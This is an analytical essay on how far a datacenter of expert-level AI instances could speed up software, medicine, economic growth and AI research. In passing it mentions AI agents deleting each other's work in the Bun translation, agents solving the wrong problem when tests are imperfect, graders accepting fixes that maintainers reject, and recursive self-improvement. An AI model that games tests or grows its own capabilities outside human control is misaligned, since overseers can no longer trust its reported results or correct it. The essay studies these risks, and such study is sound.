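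Part of the speed came from tolerating mistakes. When Lin required every change to be perfect, one small error could stop the whole system because many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it. Allowing some errors worked better, since other agents soon fixed them and the error rate stayed roughly constant. A browser under construction can be slightly broken for an hour, but the same policy would be much harder to defend in a chemical plant or a clinical trial.

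The agents also followed bad instructions faithfully. When told to implement the official specifications for web pages, they spent time on features that hardly anyone uses. Lin also blames his own instructions for an early design that could never have grown into a complete browser. Members of a human software team, to which Fortune (2026) likened Cursor's system, would probably have complained about such instructions.

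The second project was a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes giving the job to 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux, a full operating system, for three kinds of processor.

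Carlini used no manager. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small file, or lock, with the task's name, and if two agents claimed the same one, the software that stored the code made the second choose another. Locks had failed at Cursor but worked here, probably because each one covered a single task instead of a file that every agent needed. However, the agents did not benefit much from copying, because each session began with an empty context and the agent spent significant time finding its way around the project.

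The project also shows that extra agents can suddenly stop being useful. At first there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, and each agent could take a different one. Building Linux was a single test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. They achieved no more than one agent would have. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the files in Linux and the new compiler for a random selection of the rest. If the result failed, the bug was in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug. A million geniuses might find many ways to divide tasks that seem serial, but in this project a person had to find the first.

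*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. New features often broke old ones, and the compiled programs ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimizations turned off.

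In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and he estimated that the job would take a small team of engineers a year, but it took 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had an interest in the result. But Bun had users who would notice if it stopped working.

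Translation is unusually easy to divide, because each of the 1,448 files already exists and its new version only has to do the same thing. Sumner still spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, had it write the rules down for the other instances, and tested the rules on three files. When he started on all the files, the instances interfered with each other within two minutes. One temporarily set aside all the instances' unfinished changes, another brought them back, and a third deleted them. He banned the commands responsible and divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 instances on each.

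At their fastest, the 64 instances wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, they finished the first translation in about two days, but none of it compiled. Claude then took about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 errors. The rest of the 11 days was mostly spent getting Bun's features and tests to work and cleaning up the code.

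### From 2,000 agents to a million

The tasks that gained from many agents had parts that one agent could finish without knowing much about the other parts, and usually a quick way to test each one. Financial research, a compiler's separate tests and the files of an existing program are examples. The tasks that did worse with many agents had steps that depended on one another, or needed every agent to know the same things. In June 2025 Anthropic put most programming in the second group. The projects of 2026 suggest that this was too pessimistic, because better models and better planning had made much more programming divisible among agents.

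None of the three large projects looked much like close human collaboration. Lin's workers never communicated with each other, and Carlini's did so mainly through files. They worked more like contractors with separate work orders than like colleagues. That may be the right way to organise instances, since it avoids the 500 billion links. But it may suit science less well, because useful connections can come from someone who knows what another group is doing.

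Cursor's 2,000 agents are only 0.2% of a million. Even fewer worked together, because Lin had divided the browser into separate streams of work, each on its own machine with about 300 agents. OpenAI used 10,000 systems for Navier–Stokes, and Anthropic's platform had 30,000 agents, but it is unclear how closely OpenAI's systems cooperated, and Anthropic's agents were presumably doing many different jobs for different people.

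The tree that Cursor used could in principle keep growing. If every planner managed ten agents, going from 300 workers to a million would take about three or four more layers. Nobody has shown that planners near the top could divide up a project well. In Cursor's runs, a mistake in the initial instructions affected hundreds of agents for days. A similar mistake in a tree of a million workers could waste a thousand times as much work before a report of the problem reached the top.

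Coordination also takes computing power. Carlini's agents read about 14 tokens for each one they wrote. In Willison's interview, the display for one of Cursor's machines showed about 25 tokens read for each one written. Agents that have to follow each other's changes will keep reading new material, so a datacenter can run fewer of them.

### Human review

All three projects relied on people to decide what to build and whether the result was good enough. This also limits how many instances are useful, because people read slowly and, unlike instances, cannot be copied.

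The Bun translation added more than a million lines of code. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, they would need about 15 months of full-time work to read it all. When the 64 instances were writing 1,300 lines a minute, keeping up would have taken about 195 reviewers, or three for every instance. With that many reviewers, the translation would have lost most of its advantage over a human team.

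Sumner therefore did not read all the code. Two other instances reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the instance that wrote it, and they were told to assume the change was wrong. They once found that new code would release the same piece of memory twice, which the Rust compiler had missed. Separate contexts clearly help, even though copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Sumner also had a test suite with about a million checks, which worked on the new version without translation because it was written in a third language. When he found a problem, he changed the instructions that had produced it rather than fixing the code by hand.

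This method can handle far more work than a human reader can, but it depends on good tests. For this reason, Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and feedback, and he warned that Claude would solve the wrong problem if they were not nearly perfect.

Automatic checks can also miss problems that nobody thought to look for. People who tried Anthropic's research system noticed that the early agents preferred websites designed to rank highly in searches over better sources such as academic papers. The automatic evaluation had missed this. In the test with two unpublished research questions, too, it was the original researchers who rejected the agents' results.

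The size of the limit depends on how much of the output people insist on checking. Suppose a company has 1,000 reviewers and each can keep up with the work of ten instances. If they check everything, the company can use 10,000 instances. To use a million, it has to accept 99% of the work without human review. That may be reasonable for translated code that is checked by a million tests. Regulators and customers are unlikely to accept it soon for a new drug or a bridge design, and for those jobs the company would do better to hire more reviewers than to start more instances.

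## What more intelligence cannot speed up

A company with unlimited geniuses would still need reviewers, laboratories, patients for its trials, customers and permits, and more intelligence does not automatically supply any of these. Amodei raised this problem himself in 2024, using the economic concept of marginal return, which is how much more gets done when one input increases slightly and everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposed asking what the marginal return to intelligence is and looking for its complementary inputs, which it needs to be productive and which become scarce once intelligence is plentiful.

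### Amodei's five limits

The first limit Amodei lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, machines take time to build, and people take time to reply. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have many theories that they cannot choose between because data from accelerators is so limited. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

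Some systems are also too complex for anyone to predict far ahead. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Halving the initial error then keeps the forecast useful for two more days, and dividing that error by a thousand adds only about 20 days.

People also impose limits, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back several technologies that work well, including nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators. The last limit on his list is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

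Amodei expects all of these limits except physical laws to loosen over time, because intelligence can find ways around them. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build instruments to collect the missing data. Clinical trials could become better run or less necessary. The geniuses he describes would therefore achieve much less in their first year than in their tenth.

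Amodei has been criticised both for overstating these bottlenecks and for understating them. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubts that anyone can be confident that most of them are unavoidable. That is fair, but Amodei's forecast depends only on the weaker claim that finding a way around them takes time. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, written in January 2025, asks how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would handle a drug customised for a single patient, which cannot go through an ordinary clinical trial. An AI system could suggest reforms, but people have suggested clever reforms of American healthcare for decades, and the political will to adopt them is missing.

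The magazine's objection seems right about the human limits. A better experimental method can spread because it works, but legislators have to vote for a better approval system. Amodei cannot count an AI breaking the law as a way around this problem, because that would be one of the dangers he warns about.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei developed these ideas most fully for biology, his former research field. He predicts that powerful AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century", and thinks it could include preventing Alzheimer's disease, eliminating most cancer and perhaps doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

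Amodei's prediction depends on the rare major discoveries behind much of biology's progress, which he thinks could come at least ten times as often. One of his reasons is that a tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. The discoveries also tend to come later than they could have. Microbiologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Many successful projects were also small and poorly funded, so money does not seem to have been the main constraint.

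These are reasonable arguments, though none is decisive. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets a better laboratory and better students, which makes the next discovery easier. CRISPR took as long as it did partly because researchers needed databases of gene sequences, which in 2005 let them see that bacteria were storing fragments of viruses. People also remember the scrappy projects that worked and forget the ones that failed.

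Amodei argues that even if geniuses could raise the rate of discovery tenfold, they could not raise it a hundredfold, because experiments have an unavoidable delay and scientists have to repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they cannot deduce.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a line of research needs twelve rounds, one after another. Each takes 50 months, of which five are an experiment that nobody can shorten. The other 45 go on thinking, planning, raising money and false starts. Twelve rounds take 600 months, or 50 years. If AI makes everything except the experiments faster, the totals are:

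| Speed of everything except the experiments | Time for twelve rounds |
|---|---|
| Today's | 50 years |
| 10 times faster | 9.5 years |
| 100 times faster | 5.5 years |
| Instant | 5 years |

At 10 to 100 times human speed, the range in Amodei's definition, 50 years of research would take between five and ten years. The example shows only that his numbers are consistent with each other, because the result depends on assuming that five months of each round can't be sped up. If that part were 25 months, the research would still take 25 years even if thinking were instant.

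To finish in one year, the researchers would have to shorten each experiment to a month or cut the number of rounds from twelve to two. Amodei expects AI to choose experiments better and learn more from each, which would reduce the number of rounds. With eight rounds instead of twelve, the minimum would be three years and four months.

The example also shows how Amodei can be open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one year. If 20 independent lines of research ran at the same time, each would finish in five years, and together they would deliver 1,000 years' worth of progress at today's rate. But after the first year, none would have completed its third round.

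Clinical trials are the obvious difficulty. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect the benefit. This fits a common rule of thumb that each group needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation among patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. He also points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and thinks two would have been enough.

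But trials also look for harm, and even a highly effective drug can have rare side effects. Researchers need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Some benefits also take years to appear. Amodei accepts this for ageing. He says scientists might double the human lifespan within the ten years his forecast covers without being able to tell that they had.

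### How much the scarce inputs matter

In the twelve-round example, no amount of thinking can replace an experiment. Real research is more flexible, because a good simulation can replace some experiments and a bigger laboratory can make up for some lack of insight. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A low value means one input is a poor replacement for another.

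The standard formula is the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Let I be the amount of intelligence and X the amount of everything else, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, output is

Y = (½I^r + ½X^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 0.5, r is −1 and output is 2IX/(I + X). With X fixed at 1, output approaches 2 as intelligence grows, so even unlimited intelligence only doubles output. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of I × X, so a millionfold increase in intelligence raises output a thousandfold.

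| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the intelligence | With a million times | With unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1,000 | no limit |

Two people can therefore agree about everything inside the datacenter and still expect very different effects from it. At σ = 0.3 or 0.5, the first tenfold increase delivers most of the possible gain, and the rest of the country of geniuses adds almost nothing until something else changes. Amodei does not give an elasticity, but his claim that the geniuses will find ways around other limits implies one that starts low and rises over the years.

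Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between genius-level intelligence and other inputs. The nearest evidence concerns capital and labour. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, cites an average estimate of 0.3 from a survey of many studies, and more recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between individual tasks, because a firm can also respond to a change in costs by giving a task to a machine instead of a person.

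Their other evidence comes from computers. When something gets cheaper and is easy to substitute for other things, people buy so much more of it that total spending on it rises. Computing has become vastly cheaper, yet the share of US private business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as we would expect if the elasticity were below 1. But the data are from 2024, before much of the spending on AI datacenters, so the share may have risen since.

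Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. A country of geniuses could presumably decide that too, in which case the weak links would be elsewhere.

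The model gives a simple formula for the most that AI could add by doing some tasks infinitely well while all others stay the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that work people could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of the economy. If AI did all of it infinitely well, output would rise by just under 20% at the same σ, equal to about nine years of growth at 2%. At σ = 0.75, output would more than triple.

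By this calculation, a country of geniuses that did only computer work would give the economy one modest boost. Amodei said in February 2026 that the economy might grow by 10–20% a year. Sustaining that growth would require either a much higher elasticity or geniuses who also automate physical work. He expects the second, and guessed that AI would revolutionise robotics a year or two after the country of geniuses arrived.

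Jones and Tonetti also model automation as spreading over time, with each new idea helping people automate more tasks, including research. If automation continues at its historical pace, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under steady growth. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gain at 19%, so the exact figures deserve little weight. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060.

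The second scenario avoids that explosion only if some essential tasks always need a person, such as calming a confused patient with dementia at night. Growth then eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. In their slower scenario, whether the last few percent of tasks can be automated hardly affects growth over the next few years, but it determines growth in the long run.

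Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links largely explain why the two groups' forecasts differ so much. Much of the dispute is about how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. It therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios that it discusses. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

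A fixed elasticity is also a crude way to describe a changing economy. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI and growth, uses a single constant for how well AI and human labour complement each other, though its description says the real pattern is likely to be more complex and to shift over time. The low estimates of σ come from ordinary changes in wages and machinery. They are good evidence about the first years after intelligence becomes cheap, when offices and laboratories are still organised for human workers, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after geniuses had spent a decade redesigning those workplaces.

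### Critics who expect less

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects much less from AI than Amodei does. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in January 2025, he guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. That is still a lot if it lasts, since after 40 years the economy would be about 22% larger than it would otherwise have been. Cowen argued that as more intelligence makes some parts of the economy very efficient, the slow parts, such as government, healthcare and education, make up more of what remains and limit growth more. In his 2024 essay, Amodei names Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised the possibility that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, though he doubts that either fully believes it.

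Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing an AI method from developing useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations adopting the products and changing how they work. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electricity because owners had to rearrange their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed to work well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

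This is strong evidence that a capable model does not transform an industry by itself. It is less clear how far the comparison with electricity holds. A model with Amodei's six properties could draw up plans for a new factory and train the staff, which an electric motor could not do. But it could not make hospitals trust it, and they would have good reason to wait for evidence from their own patients.

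Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree with Amodei for a different reason. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), written for Epoch AI, they argue that AI will have huge economic effects but that research will produce only a small part of them. In their view, research and development has contributed less to past growth than people assume, and growth also depends on investing in more equipment and spreading existing methods. A researcher's job also includes a lot besides abstract reasoning, such as handling equipment and coordinating with other people. By the time AI can do the whole job, it will probably be able to do many other jobs too, and these far outnumber research jobs.

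The CES formula helps explain their position. Adding only intelligence soon brings little benefit because other inputs are scarce, while automating work throughout the economy increases many inputs at once. If they are right, most of the money will not come from a datacenter full of brilliant scientists, though cures still may, because more shop assistants and accountants would do little for Alzheimer's disease. This objection therefore weakens Amodei's hopes for growth more than his hopes for medicine.

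### Fast, but not infinitely fast

Patel made the opposite case to Amodei in their February 2026 interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He suggested that people blame slow diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through the economy, when the real problem is that the models cannot do the job. In his view, an AI worker should be easier to hire than a person, because it can read a company's files in minutes and an employer can hire more copies of one that has proved itself. Yet companies still pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages.

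Amodei replied that diffusion is real and takes time even when a product works well. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is easy to install, but at a large company the lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and leaders have to explain the purchase to managers two levels down and plan how 3,000 developers will use it. Individual programmers and start-ups adopt such tools many months earlier. He described two fast exponential curves, one for what the models can do and another, somewhat behind it, for their use in the economy. As evidence, he cited Anthropic's revenue, which had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025.

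Amodei agreed with Patel that the country of geniuses did not exist yet, and said that everyone in Washington would know if it did. Tenfold growth in revenue shows only that adoption can be fast when it starts from almost nothing, and Amodei expected the growth to slow.

Patel then asked why a company that expected a country of geniuses within a few years was not buying all the computing power it could. Amodei explained that a company has to order datacenters a year or two in advance. Anthropic's annual revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, and it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it grew tenfold in each of those two years. Suppose Anthropic committed to spending $1 trillion a year on computing power from then on. If revenue grew only fivefold each year, it would be $250 billion, and if the tenfold growth came a year late, it would be $100 billion. Amodei said that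 even revenue of $800 billion would leave the company bankrupt.

Amodei was fairly confident about the technology and had a hunch that the country of geniuses was one or two years away. He was less sure how long trillions of dollars in revenue would take to follow, and suggested one or two years, or five at most. Even a cure for every disease would have to be manufactured, approved and distributed before it paid for the computers used to find it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic was planning at least ten gigawatts of computing capacity over the next few years, while OpenAI had announced deals for more than 30.

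Patel disagreed, saying he would happily spend $5 trillion to run a real country of human geniuses. If banks and drug companies were slow to hire them, he said, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. This is a good objection to the idea that customers' caution alone would hold back revenue. But a drug company run by geniuses would still need trials and approval, and its debts would fall due in the meantime. Amodei's caution is consistent with his five limits, but it could also mean that he is less certain about the date than his public forecasts suggest. His purchases alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

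### From faster work to finished products

Software is the best place to look for early effects, because programmers adopted AI quickly and do not have to wait for biological experiments. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly (summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

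The first two figures could both be true if coding was 36% of the work of producing a release and the rest went no faster. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would then increase releases by 30%, and even instant coding would increase them by only 56%. This calculation is rough, since the real process is surely messier, the 180% is the top of a range, and more activity is not the same as more speed. The lack of extra downloads suggests another limit after release. Users have only so much time to try new programs, and some of the additional ones may not have been worth trying.

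Amodei gave similar figures for his own company in February. By then, models were writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, but he estimated that they sped up its work as a whole by only 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Patel asked where the renaissance of software was, and cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. That study tested tools from early 2025, which are now well out of date. Amodei said that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable and would keep growing as the company removed whatever still slowed the rest of the process. His estimates are consistent with growing gains, though he heads a company that sells the tools.

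Medicine has longer delays. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to design drugs, says it took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The drug, rentosertib, was in human trials by 2022. Results from a 71-patient trial came out in 2025, and larger trials still had to follow. Even if AI had designed the drug in a day, most of the delay would have remained.

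AI could also help by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If geniuses could raise that to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, without any trial running faster. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) shows little sign of this. Drugs discovered with AI passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 80–90% of the time, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, close to the usual rate. Only about ten drugs had got that far, and all of them came from much weaker AI than today's. Still, the pattern suggests that AI had become better at designing molecules than at working out which biological target a drug should act on to cure the disease.

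If AI learns to do both, progress will be limited by the trials themselves and the agencies that judge them. Amodei said in February that he expected AI to speed up drug discovery so much that the approval process would become backlogged. He wants the FDA to move faster on drugs whose benefits are large and obvious, since its procedures date from an era of drugs that barely work. Approval alone would not get the drugs to everyone. The world has had a polio vaccine for more than 50 years, and health workers are still trying to reach the last places where the disease survives.

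## Whether the population would stay at expert level

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes what a country of geniuses could achieve in five to ten years, and he treats their ability as roughly constant over that time. Commenters on LessWrong objected as soon as the essay appeared. One complained that Amodei gave no reason to expect AI progress to stop at the level of the best humans, and that if he thought people would deliberately hold it there, he should say so.

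A million fast experts could do AI research as well as biology. If they succeeded, their successors would be better than any human expert and would work on AI too. The phrase would then describe only a short stage. AI companies seem likely to use the experts this way. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading American AI company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that its sole objective will be to make itself smarter.

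The objection came up again after Amodei's January 2026 essay. In a LessWrong discussion, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, one writer thought that such a nation would "very obviously" begin full recursive self-improvement. A reply suggested that it might hold back, because AIs smarter than people would see the danger of building something much smarter than themselves. But this reply assumes that the instances would decide, when the company that owns them might decide instead.

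Amodei never claimed that the population would stay at expert level. In footnote 10 of the 2024 essay, he had already accepted that AI would probably improve itself, though he expected decreasing marginal returns to intelligence to limit the effect. He claimed that, for science outside AI, improvement beyond expert level would not matter much, because laboratories and trials would still determine the rate of progress.

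This is a reasonable answer for medicine. It is weaker for AI research, where most experiments run on computers and aren't slowed by cell growth, and for dangers such as cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

A short stage can still be important. In 2026 another LessWrong commenter found it suspicious that Amodei worried about 50 million geniuses in a datacenter when 50 trillion much faster ones might follow. Someone replied that the millions would come first, so a society that could not cope with them would never face the trillions.

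### Whether progress would speed itself up

The expert-level stage would be short only if AI can do AI research and that research makes models more capable. The AI researchers would also have to improve at least as fast as further progress gets harder, and they would need enough computing power for experiments.

A model that met Amodei's definition could surely do most of what AI researchers do, though today's models still fall well short of that.

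Better algorithms could feed back into research by letting the same chips run more copies, or by making each copy more able. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models these effects separately, treating research as many tasks that must all be done. In this model, while people must still do some of the tasks, extra copies soon stop helping. Making the copies more able does help, because it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

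Suppose AI does all the research. In the growth model used earlier for duplicated research, technology at level A improves at a rate proportional to A^(−β) × L^λ, where L is the number of researchers. If algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many researchers, L grows in proportion to A, and the rate becomes proportional to

A^(λ − β)

Progress therefore speeds up by itself if r = λ/β is greater than 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research, which are between 1.2 and 1.9, but warns that the data are limited and the models simplified.

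The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that efficiency first doubles after 7.6 months, which matches one estimate that the efficiency of algorithms has been tripling each year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% longer | 10.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 6.3 years |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 4.7 years |
| 1.9 | 18% shorter | 3 years |

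These times are for research that starts at today's pace. If the geniuses made the research workforce a hundred times as large from the start, progress at λ = 0.6 would begin about 16 times faster, and the slowest case in the table would take eight months. So if thinking were the only input, the stage would be short whether or not r was above 1.

Uneven progress could end the acceleration early. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of two necessary processes that each use half the total compute. If AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Some algorithms also have natural limits. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. The result would be what they call a growth spurt, a temporary acceleration that fades when the easy improvements run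 out.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Running a datacenter full of geniuses would use many of the same chips. A fixed stock of chips need not stop the acceleration if extra thinking can replace experiments. Researchers might, for example, design experiments more carefully or learn the same thing from smaller ones. But if every promising idea still needs a large test, the geniuses would spend most of their time waiting for one another's results.

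In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this using spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which a company raises its research computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing.

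Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means computing power and researchers can easily replace each other. Their other model accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the models it is meant to improve, progress depends on how many such experiments can be run, and each has become more expensive even as computing has become cheaper. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

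In the CES formula, with thinking and computing power given equal weight, a million times as much thinking raises research effort about 320,000-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, but not at all if it is zero.

The data are not enough to tell which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company's research computing was always one-third of its training computing. If the true ratio changed much over time, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

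One reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that this does not change their conclusion if that factor stays fixed. But geniuses would probably try to raise it first, and might well succeed, by working out better rules for predicting how a small model's results carry over to a large one.

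Training could also be a limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that, in the initial stage of training, algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements help only at larger scales, a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop benefiting from better algorithms, even if its geniuses kept inventing them.

The number of chips is growing, though, because more capable AI brings in more revenue and investment to buy them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Local opposition could slow this growth, as it helped cancel at least 20 American datacenter projects in the first three months of 2026. Still, a shortage of computing power seems more likely to keep the population at expert level for several years than for a decade.

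### Skills that need practice

The research might also succeed at making models better at AI research without making them much better at anything else. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a datacenter of geniuses largely cut off from the economy would not become superintelligent in general. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An isolated population could keep raising its scores on its own tests while hardly improving at the real tasks those tests are meant to represent.

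Reed thinks that models become good at what they can practise. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself, so the internet contains billions of examples of the task being done. For most other tasks, the internet contains descriptions and advice. Training a model on descriptions and advice is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learning algorithm would not help much without the relevant data.

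He also doubts that the geniuses could simulate the missing data. They would already need to understand real negotiations and product launches to know whether simulated ones were realistic. Some information, such as what customers will pay for, does not exist until customers make their choices. He mentions that the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on a well-known test. Such graders are likely to be even less reliable at judging how well a company is run.

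Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. They think the narrow kind is more likely to accelerate in the near term. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this pattern.

Reed's argument is persuasive about speed, but it assumes the datacenter is isolated. AI companies have customers in most industries, and Amodei's geniuses could order materials and direct experiments, so they could get practice, though only as fast as customers and laboratories allowed. The argument also applies to how the population would become expert in the first place. If it is right, automated AI research alone would not produce laureates in every field, and the population might far surpass human experts at programming before it matched them in other fields.

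### Measurements from 2026

AI companies published much more about AI's part in their own research in 2026, nearly all of it self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. It also said that a system able to design its own successor without people did not exist yet and was not inevitable. The table adds figures Anthropic published in September and others that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

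| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" at Anthropic | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview | About 4-fold | Anthropic staff, judging themselves |
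| Productivity gain from AI among technical workers | 1.4- to 2-fold | METR survey, workers judging themselves |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 64% in April, against 50% for models from 2025 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing used to run coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |

Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. This is consistent with the 26%. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and the rest went no faster, overall progress would speed up by only about 35%. The actual speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower because people supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic has a commercial interest in reporting impressive figures, which makes this unflattering finding more believable.

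An outside test by METR, on speeding up the training of a small language model, supports the same conclusion. Volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster. Each 1% gain had taken them about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Each of the six AI models could spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to robots that help to pick apples. Several researchers have remarked that the agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements.

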